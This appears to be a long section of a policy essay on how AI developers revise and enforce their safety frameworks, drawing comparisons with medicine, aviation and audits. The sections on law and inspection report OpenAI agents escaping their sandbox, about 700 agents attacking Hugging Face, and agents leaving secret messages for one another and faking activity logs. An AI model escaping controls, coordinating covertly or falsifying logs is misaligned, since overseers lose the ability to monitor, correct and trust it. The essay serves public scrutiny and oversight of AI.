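Doctors have a little more power over their own rules than the table suggests. The Lawndale practice wrote its own protocol for heart failure, partly with its pay in mind, but the guidelines it drew on stayed in force whatever the practice decided. The engineers who worked on Challenger are more like AI safety staff, because Thiokol and NASA set their own limits on O-ring damage. One difference is that NASA, as a government agency, had no shares to give its engineers.

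AI developers usually pay staff partly in shares. Anthropic had gone public by November 2026, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), so its employees' shares now have a daily market price. If a strict reading of the framework delayed a release and the share price fell by 5% as a result, an employee with $1 million in shares would lose $50,000, whereas a family doctor who orders one more test loses a few minutes. Shares also give staff a reason to avoid any scandal that would frighten investors, but this incentive is limited because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, however many people a catastrophe harms.

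Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company, such as shares, or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The policy sets no such condition for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the reports.

Many safety staff took the job because they worry about AI, and this should make them stricter than their pay alone would. But the same worry can also lead them to favour releasing a model. Anthropic argues that a responsible developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. An employee who believes this has both a safety reason and a financial reason to want the next model released, and may find it hard to tell which one convinced them.

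Holden Karnofsky advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and led the work on version 3.0 of the policy. He expected that, under the previous version, the company would have to pause or slow down unilaterally if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He was defending a policy he had helped to write, and the pressure was one of his arguments for it, but admitting to it also reflects poorly on his employer.

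### Counting the changes that companies do not mention

If companies revise their rules in their own favour, this should be visible in successive versions. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that had published one, along with anything the companies had written about their changes. Seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

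A commitment was any statement in which the developer undertook to do something, whether the verb was "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it altered any of the following:

- what the commitment covered
- what triggered it
- who had to act
- how firmly it bound the company
- what the company would publish
- what would follow from a test result

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision. A change was "announced" if the account made clear that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was "silent". This gives two versions of the silent revision rate:

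strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies had published accounts for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no accounts.

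Three examples illustrate the categories. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and stated this plainly in its changelog. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every twelve, but described the change in its changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. It replaced this with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion, and did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

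Zhu also recorded the direction of each change and found 306 material changes across all twelve pairs, not counting new commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, slightly fewer than half of all the changes would be weakenings. The count cannot show whether a framework became less protective overall, because dropping a promise to pause training and dropping a promise to hold a meeting each count as one change.

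On the strict measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies mentioned the general area of a change about as often whether they had weakened or strengthened a commitment, but they were less likely to make the change clear when they had weakened one.

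The study's main weakness is its coding. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu had also written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis. When the model repeated its coding, its results differed from Zhu's on which changes were partially announced. After Zhu re-examined those cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Codes from two other Claude models largely matched the final ones on what had changed, but much less on what the company had announced. All these models come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

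The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. The strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate 20% when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment. Nobody has calculated a similar rate for rules in other industries, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusual.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026 had the largest number of material changes of any revision. Zhu counted 86, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. Of the 86, 58 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient measure. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but it did not do so for this one.

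The main changes are clear from a comparison with the text of Anthropic's version 2.2.

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards against weapons misuse | Required | Still a commitment |
| Training a model without the required security | Pause until the security is in place | No general duty to pause |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
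| Arguing that the risk from misaligned models is acceptable | Required once a model could do a junior researcher's job | Recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Plans for better safeguards | No public list of goals | Public goals on which the company grades itself |

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not protect a dangerous model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. The new goals, listed in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, include "moonshot" projects in security and central records of all critical AI development. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments", though it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

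One of Anthropic's unannounced changes concerned hacking. In version 2.2, it had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Its only entry was cyber operations, and Anthropic said it would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models with advanced skills in this area. Version 3.0 dropped the list. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, in effect taking the precaution it had deleted, so its staff's judgement was stricter than the new rule.

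Anthropic gave several reasons for the overhaul. Its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the biological risk from a model was either low or high, so reaching a threshold did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

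Anthropic's central reason for loosening the rule was a collective-action problem, in which each party does worse by acting responsibly alone. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It was loosening the rule in case it later had to choose between breaking it and falling behind.

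### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause had always been conditional. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. By version 2.2 the condition was weaker. Under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would also admit the danger and press the American government to act.

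Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors were careless, and now it begins with weaker ones that it will raise in certain circumstances. It has promised to delay development or release if necessary in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
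- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with a competitor whose protections are weak, the situation described in its collective-action argument. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is strong enough, and it expects to often have too little information. It has promised to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, but not to delay a model in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too.

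OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar provisions. Zhu notes that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable ones, and that Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models. Each provision is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that one careless developer could allow the other companies to relax their safeguards. In contrast, a clinic is still bound by a malaria guideline when a neighbouring clinic ignores it.

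### Learning from a bad rule, or breaking a promise

Karnofsky pushed for version 3.0 for about a year and saw it mainly as a correction of design flaws. He rejects the idea that it was a reluctant response to politics. He thinks the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. For example, Anthropic had to make its models hard to trick into helping with biological weapons, and that requirement drew researchers, engineers and customer teams into work they would otherwise have put off.

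For more capable models, Karnofsky thought that meeting the goal of protecting a model's weights from governments would require a pause of perhaps several years, and he did not think Anthropic should make that sacrifice alone. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares the new goals to trying to beat a personal best instead of the world record. He also thinks that people who consider a rule unreasonable will try to follow its wording and neglect its purpose.

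He even disagrees with part of the company's reasoning. He does not regard the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, Anthropic could not persuade them to slow down by setting an example or offering to slow down too.

The two GovAI analysts who examined the revision disliked it at first but later changed their minds. They still thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might loosen their own rules without adding anything in return. But Anthropic's alternatives were to fall behind, or to keep the promise and then invoke the footnote, and they preferred a company that was honest about what it would do. They also thought Anthropic could have promised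 more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

Critics object less to the new rule than to how Anthropic's staff had presented the old one. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, one commenter reported that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. The commenter also recalled warning them that Anthropic could not protect its models from governments and would have to change the requirement, and said they had dismissed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he had only described the conditions for a pause in the policy at the time, and had not claimed that the policy would never change. The commenter compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then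 rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

The commenter's account of private conversations is one person's recollection, but Karnofsky accepts that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. If the commenter is right about what employees believed, their unwritten understanding was stricter than the written policy, which included the footnote and a procedure for changing the rules. Like a mindline, this understanding spread through conversation. People outside the company relied on it, but it did not protect them once the company decided to follow a different rule.

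Anthropic's staff did not always agree on what the written rule required. Karnofsky recalls that some believed the security standard for current models meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025 by excluding theft by such employees from the standard's scope.

### When employees speak publicly

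The people who apply a company's rules may not all share the company's interpretation of them. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The more than 1,200 signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

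The statement is weak evidence that staff and companies disagree. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also published its own message of support, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement is better evidence of competition, because the signers wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

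In another letter, employees opposed their employers more clearly. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on its use of their models. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the military at the time, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute was about military contracts rather than safety frameworks, but it shows that staff will sometimes oppose a profitable decision under their own names.

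In November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

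These sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. It is also unclear how many of the sources apply a framework in their jobs. If they include the people who test models, a published finding of low risk could reflect the executives' judgement more than the testers'. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, which should make disagreement between testers and executives easier to detect.

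### Learning, competition or drift

In Version 3.0, Anthropic made a large change, defended it at length and admitted that it was giving something up, which does not look much like the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA. Learning explains why Anthropic kept the safeguards that had worked and added Risk Reports, while competition explains why it dropped the promise to pause. The two explanations are hard to separate because the requirements that Anthropic found least realistic would also have held it back most.

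Some of the smaller revisions look more like drift. In October 2024 Anthropic qualified its original promise to pause by allowing executives to approve temporary measures instead. It described this revision as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic also excluded skilled insiders from the threats covered by its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard.

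In July 2026, about two weeks before it published the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research. A model would not cross it if AI tools greatly sped up progress but only by enough to offset a slowdown from other causes.

Anthropic defended the last two changes by arguing that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to a danger that comes mainly from large numbers of users, and that progress at a steady pace is not the runaway acceleration the threshold was meant to catch. Both arguments are plausible, but so were many that NASA's engineers made. Other revisions tightened the rules. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

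Anthropic's future behaviour could help distinguish the explanations. If competition was the main cause, Anthropic would likely accept a binding duty to pause once its rivals have the same duty. If the old rule was simply a bad design, Anthropic would have little reason to bring it back even then. If the cause was drift, the Roadmap would show a series of missed goals that the company replaced with easier ones.

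Anthropic's decision in November that it had met the AI research threshold began an early test of its revised policy. Version 2.2 would have required a model at the highest research threshold to be protected against theft by states, and Karnofsky expected that requirement to mean a long pause. The current policy only recommends that protection. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. The length of that delay and the protection added during it would show how close Anthropic came to doing voluntarily what its old rule required.

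## How law and outside inspection change the comparison

A doctor who departs from a guideline may have to justify the decision in court, and a pilot who breaks a flight rule can lose their licence. AI developers have faced comparable consequences only recently. The first American law on whether they follow their own safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, and outside inspectors began working at the leading companies later that year.

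### What a departure costs a doctor

In England, a patient who sues for negligence must show that the doctor's care fell below an acceptable standard. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor meets that standard by following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that the practice must stand up to logical analysis.

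Brian Hurwitz, a doctor who studies medical law, explained in *Legal and political considerations of clinical practice guidelines* (1999) that courts usually hear about guidelines through expert witnesses. Whether a doctor followed a guideline does not by itself settle whether they were negligent, so English law leaves room for a sound mindline. A doctor who ignored a guideline has a defence if respected colleagues do the same and can give good reasons. The Tanzanian clinicians' habit of treating malaria after a negative test might have met the *Bolam* standard, because so many of them shared it, but it would have been hard to defend under *Bolitho*, which requires good reasons.

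Safety staff have no large independent profession that a court could consult in the same way. Most people who have applied a safety framework work for a few competing developers, so a court that asked what responsible practitioners accept would largely be asking those companies.

In American courts, guidelines have hurt doctors more often than they have helped. *Practice guidelines and malpractice litigation* (Hyams and colleagues, 1995) examined 259 malpractice claims and found that guidelines played a part in only 17. Patients used them against the doctor in 12 of these, and doctors used them in their own defence in 4.

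The threat of a lawsuit changes what doctors do. American states once commonly judged doctors against local custom, and many later switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes compared treatment rates before and after the switch in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013). The gap between state and national rates shrank by 30% to 50%, but patients' health did not measurably change.

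Frakes and Jonathan Gruber then studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over their care. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), they estimated that this immunity cut spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued had apparently been ordering extra care that did little good. Safety staff under legal threat would probably keep closer to their frameworks too, but that would protect the public only if the frameworks required the right things.

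### How pilots can admit a mistake

Punishment can also teach people to keep quiet, and aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew took the controller's approach clearance to mean they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

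The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American pilots, responded by inviting reports of such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else can use the information. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty for a violation, although it can still record the violation. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

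Denmark provides some evidence that protecting people who report incidents changes their behaviour. In 2001, it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Peter Nørbjerg, in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003), recorded a rise from about 15 reports in one year to more than 900 in the next. Incidents almost certainly did not increase 60-fold, so most must previously have gone unreported. The figures do not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

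AI developers have no such arrangement with a regulator. When Anthropic listed its four missed requirements in 2024, it risked embarrassment but not a fine. A developer that published a similar list about a legally binding framework would give the authorities evidence against itself. In aviation, pilots report their own mistakes to protect their licences. A similar arrangement for AI developers would have to protect the company, because the penalties fall on it.

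### What the new laws require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies its main duties to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and must not make misleading statements about doing so. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

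The developer still chooses most of what goes into its safety plan. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can lawfully weaken its plan if it publishes and justifies the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred a New York bill whose text at the time would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

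California's lawmakers also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies keep risk assessments of models used only internally out of public view, as long as the companies gave the state confidential summaries.

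New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, ended up much closer to California's law than to the original bill. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has enacted a similar law.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their safety frameworks contain. Developers can choose to comply through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must have a safety framework, carry it out and send each update to the AI Office, which enforces the Act. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

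| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

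The possible fines for a large company differ greatly between Europe and California. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. California would have to prove at least 600 violations to fine it that much.

None of these penalties falls on the person who misjudged a model. The California fine for failing to comply with the company's own framework is a penalty on the developer, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. By contrast, a patient can often sue a doctor by name, although an insurer or hospital usually pays. A medical board can also end a doctor's career, whereas no board licenses safety staff. Safety staff are therefore freer than doctors to use their judgement without acting defensively, but they also have less to lose personally if they defer to an executive who wants a release.

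The California law bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks when they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. This may help when the meaning of a rule is disputed, which Anthropic's internal complaint system handles poorly, because an employee could report a violation to the attorney general based on a reasonable literal reading instead of accepting the officer's interpretation.

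However, an employee who sues under the Act can win only a court order and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025), though other California employment laws may offer more. The Act also excludes contractors, so it does not protect outside testers who find a weak safeguard.

### After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

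The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards looked like the first test of SB 53. In February 2026, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, the state does not appear to have announced any penalty over the release.

In a court case, a judge rather than OpenAI would have decided what the framework meant. OpenAI would have had to persuade the judge that its narrow reading was correct to defeat a charge that it had broken the framework. A weaker argument might have been enough to defeat a separate charge that it had misled the public about complying, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

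In July, OpenAI's escaped models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, unless this happens during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

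KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that even an incident that meets the law's reporting threshold is reported to a state office rather than the public. ZwillGen notes that the state must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. For now, outsiders have no official count to compare with what companies disclose. At the same August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

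California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued in November.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The suit names OpenAI's foundation and its operating company but no individual, and it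 leaves room to add other defendants later.

The fines Bonta wants are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court could also count every misled customer, which would make the total much larger. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the other remedies, which include giving up profits and changing its practices under a court order.

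OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If the complaint is accurate, legal pressure revealed about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had, but not much detail about them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

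Advocacy groups have used the same unfair competition law more broadly. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four groups, asks a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the threat of damages deters less than it does in medicine, where an insurer can pay for the harm a doctor causes and charge careless doctors more.

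### Do binding promises become firmer or vaguer?

When a court can enforce a company's promises, the company has a reason to keep them, but also a reason to promise less. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* takes the hopeful view that SB 53 can turn voluntary commitments into ones that outsiders can evaluate and enforce. A more pessimistic view is that company lawyers will weaken the commitments by changing "we will" to "we may".

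Anthropic's response to the law fits both views. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If a court accepted that only the compliance framework is legally binding, a watchdog that accused Anthropic of breaking the voluntary policy could not rely on SB 53's duty to follow a framework, which the Midas Project tried to use against OpenAI. The watchdog would have to show that Anthropic had misled the public about the policy.

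A defender of this arrangement can argue that it keeps the voluntary policy ambitious, because Anthropic can set a difficult goal in that policy, miss it and say so without paying a fine. The compliance framework gives the state a stable set of promises to enforce. In August 2026 Anthropic admitted, under the new law, that its weapons classifiers had been off for contractors, so legal exposure has not stopped it from disclosing embarrassing failures.

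A critic can reply that Anthropic has moved its enforceable promises into a document few people read, while its better-known policy gets the praise. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from the better-known policy two months after SB 53 took effect.

Other evidence weakens the link that the timing suggests. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for that revision for about a year, so he began before California passed the law. Phrases such as "may consider" were also common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Competition could explain that pattern as well as the law could.

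Comparing successive versions of the compliance framework would be a better test, but outsiders cannot do this. Zhu found that the framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from its hosting site, so readers cannot check whether the changelog leaves anything out. The law does seem to have shaped how Anthropic explains its revisions, since the changelog is itemised and the company's promise to publish and justify material changes within 30 days closely follows the wording of SB 53.

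Zhu argues that California and the EU are wrong to require a company to justify a revision to its safety framework without also requiring it to list every change. A company can give an honest reason for a new framework without mentioning that one of its tests has become optional. A complete list would not stop companies from making their promises vaguer, but it would let other people see the changes.

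The law may change too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. An expert told the magazine that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Meanwhile, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law on disclosing training data as a breach of free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine other AI disclosure laws.

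### Who pays the auditor

A duty to follow a framework does little unless somebody checks. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the next contract if they report bad news. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the effect of this arrangement on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

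Gujarat already required many factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. The researchers worked with the state's regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers changed several conditions together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
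- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests dishonest reporting. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it did not. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better people.

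The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, was more favourable to judgement. The regulator doubled its inspections at some of 960 plants and had to choose the additional visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, because inspectors had been much better at finding the worst polluters when they chose which plants to visit. The paper estimates that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The inspectors' unwritten knowledge was valuable in Gujarat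 when they worked for the regulator, but the auditors' expertise was of little use when the plants paid them.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

The METR team with employee-like access at Anthropic has the most independence so far. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it compared the team's six members to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

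METR's policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It therefore has less financial reason to please the companies it evaluates than Gujarat's auditors had. But Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement, so METR has some reason to be tactful if it wants to keep its access. Redactions can matter too, since Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment of the company's research pace.

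OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each with an agreed scope. They will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

An earlier inquiry shows how much an agreed scope can exclude. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had responded. They still found serious problems with the models' behaviour, including that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.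 But the inquiry revealed little about whether OpenAI's staff had followed their own rules.

The yearly procedural review that Anthropic itself commissions addresses that question more directly. But a review of procedure alone could have confirmed that an auditor in Gujarat visited every plant and filed every form, while missing that the readings were false.

The auditing arrangement promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks most like Gujarat's original system. Six companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that each had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors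 before they know the standards. As of early December there were no audits to judge.

Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to require outside inspection, and includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a federal law (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A law could also adopt the Gujarat conditions by collecting fees from all developers and letting a public body assign the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations have the expertise and some already work closely with one company.

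Repeat measurements would be easier to introduce. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests, or retry attacks that its testers reported as unsuccessful, and publish how often the results differed. This would show whether staff had measured a model honestly. But the second team could offer only another opinion on a judgement such as whether the model "significantly helps" someone build a weapon, although that opinion would come from people with no shares in the company.
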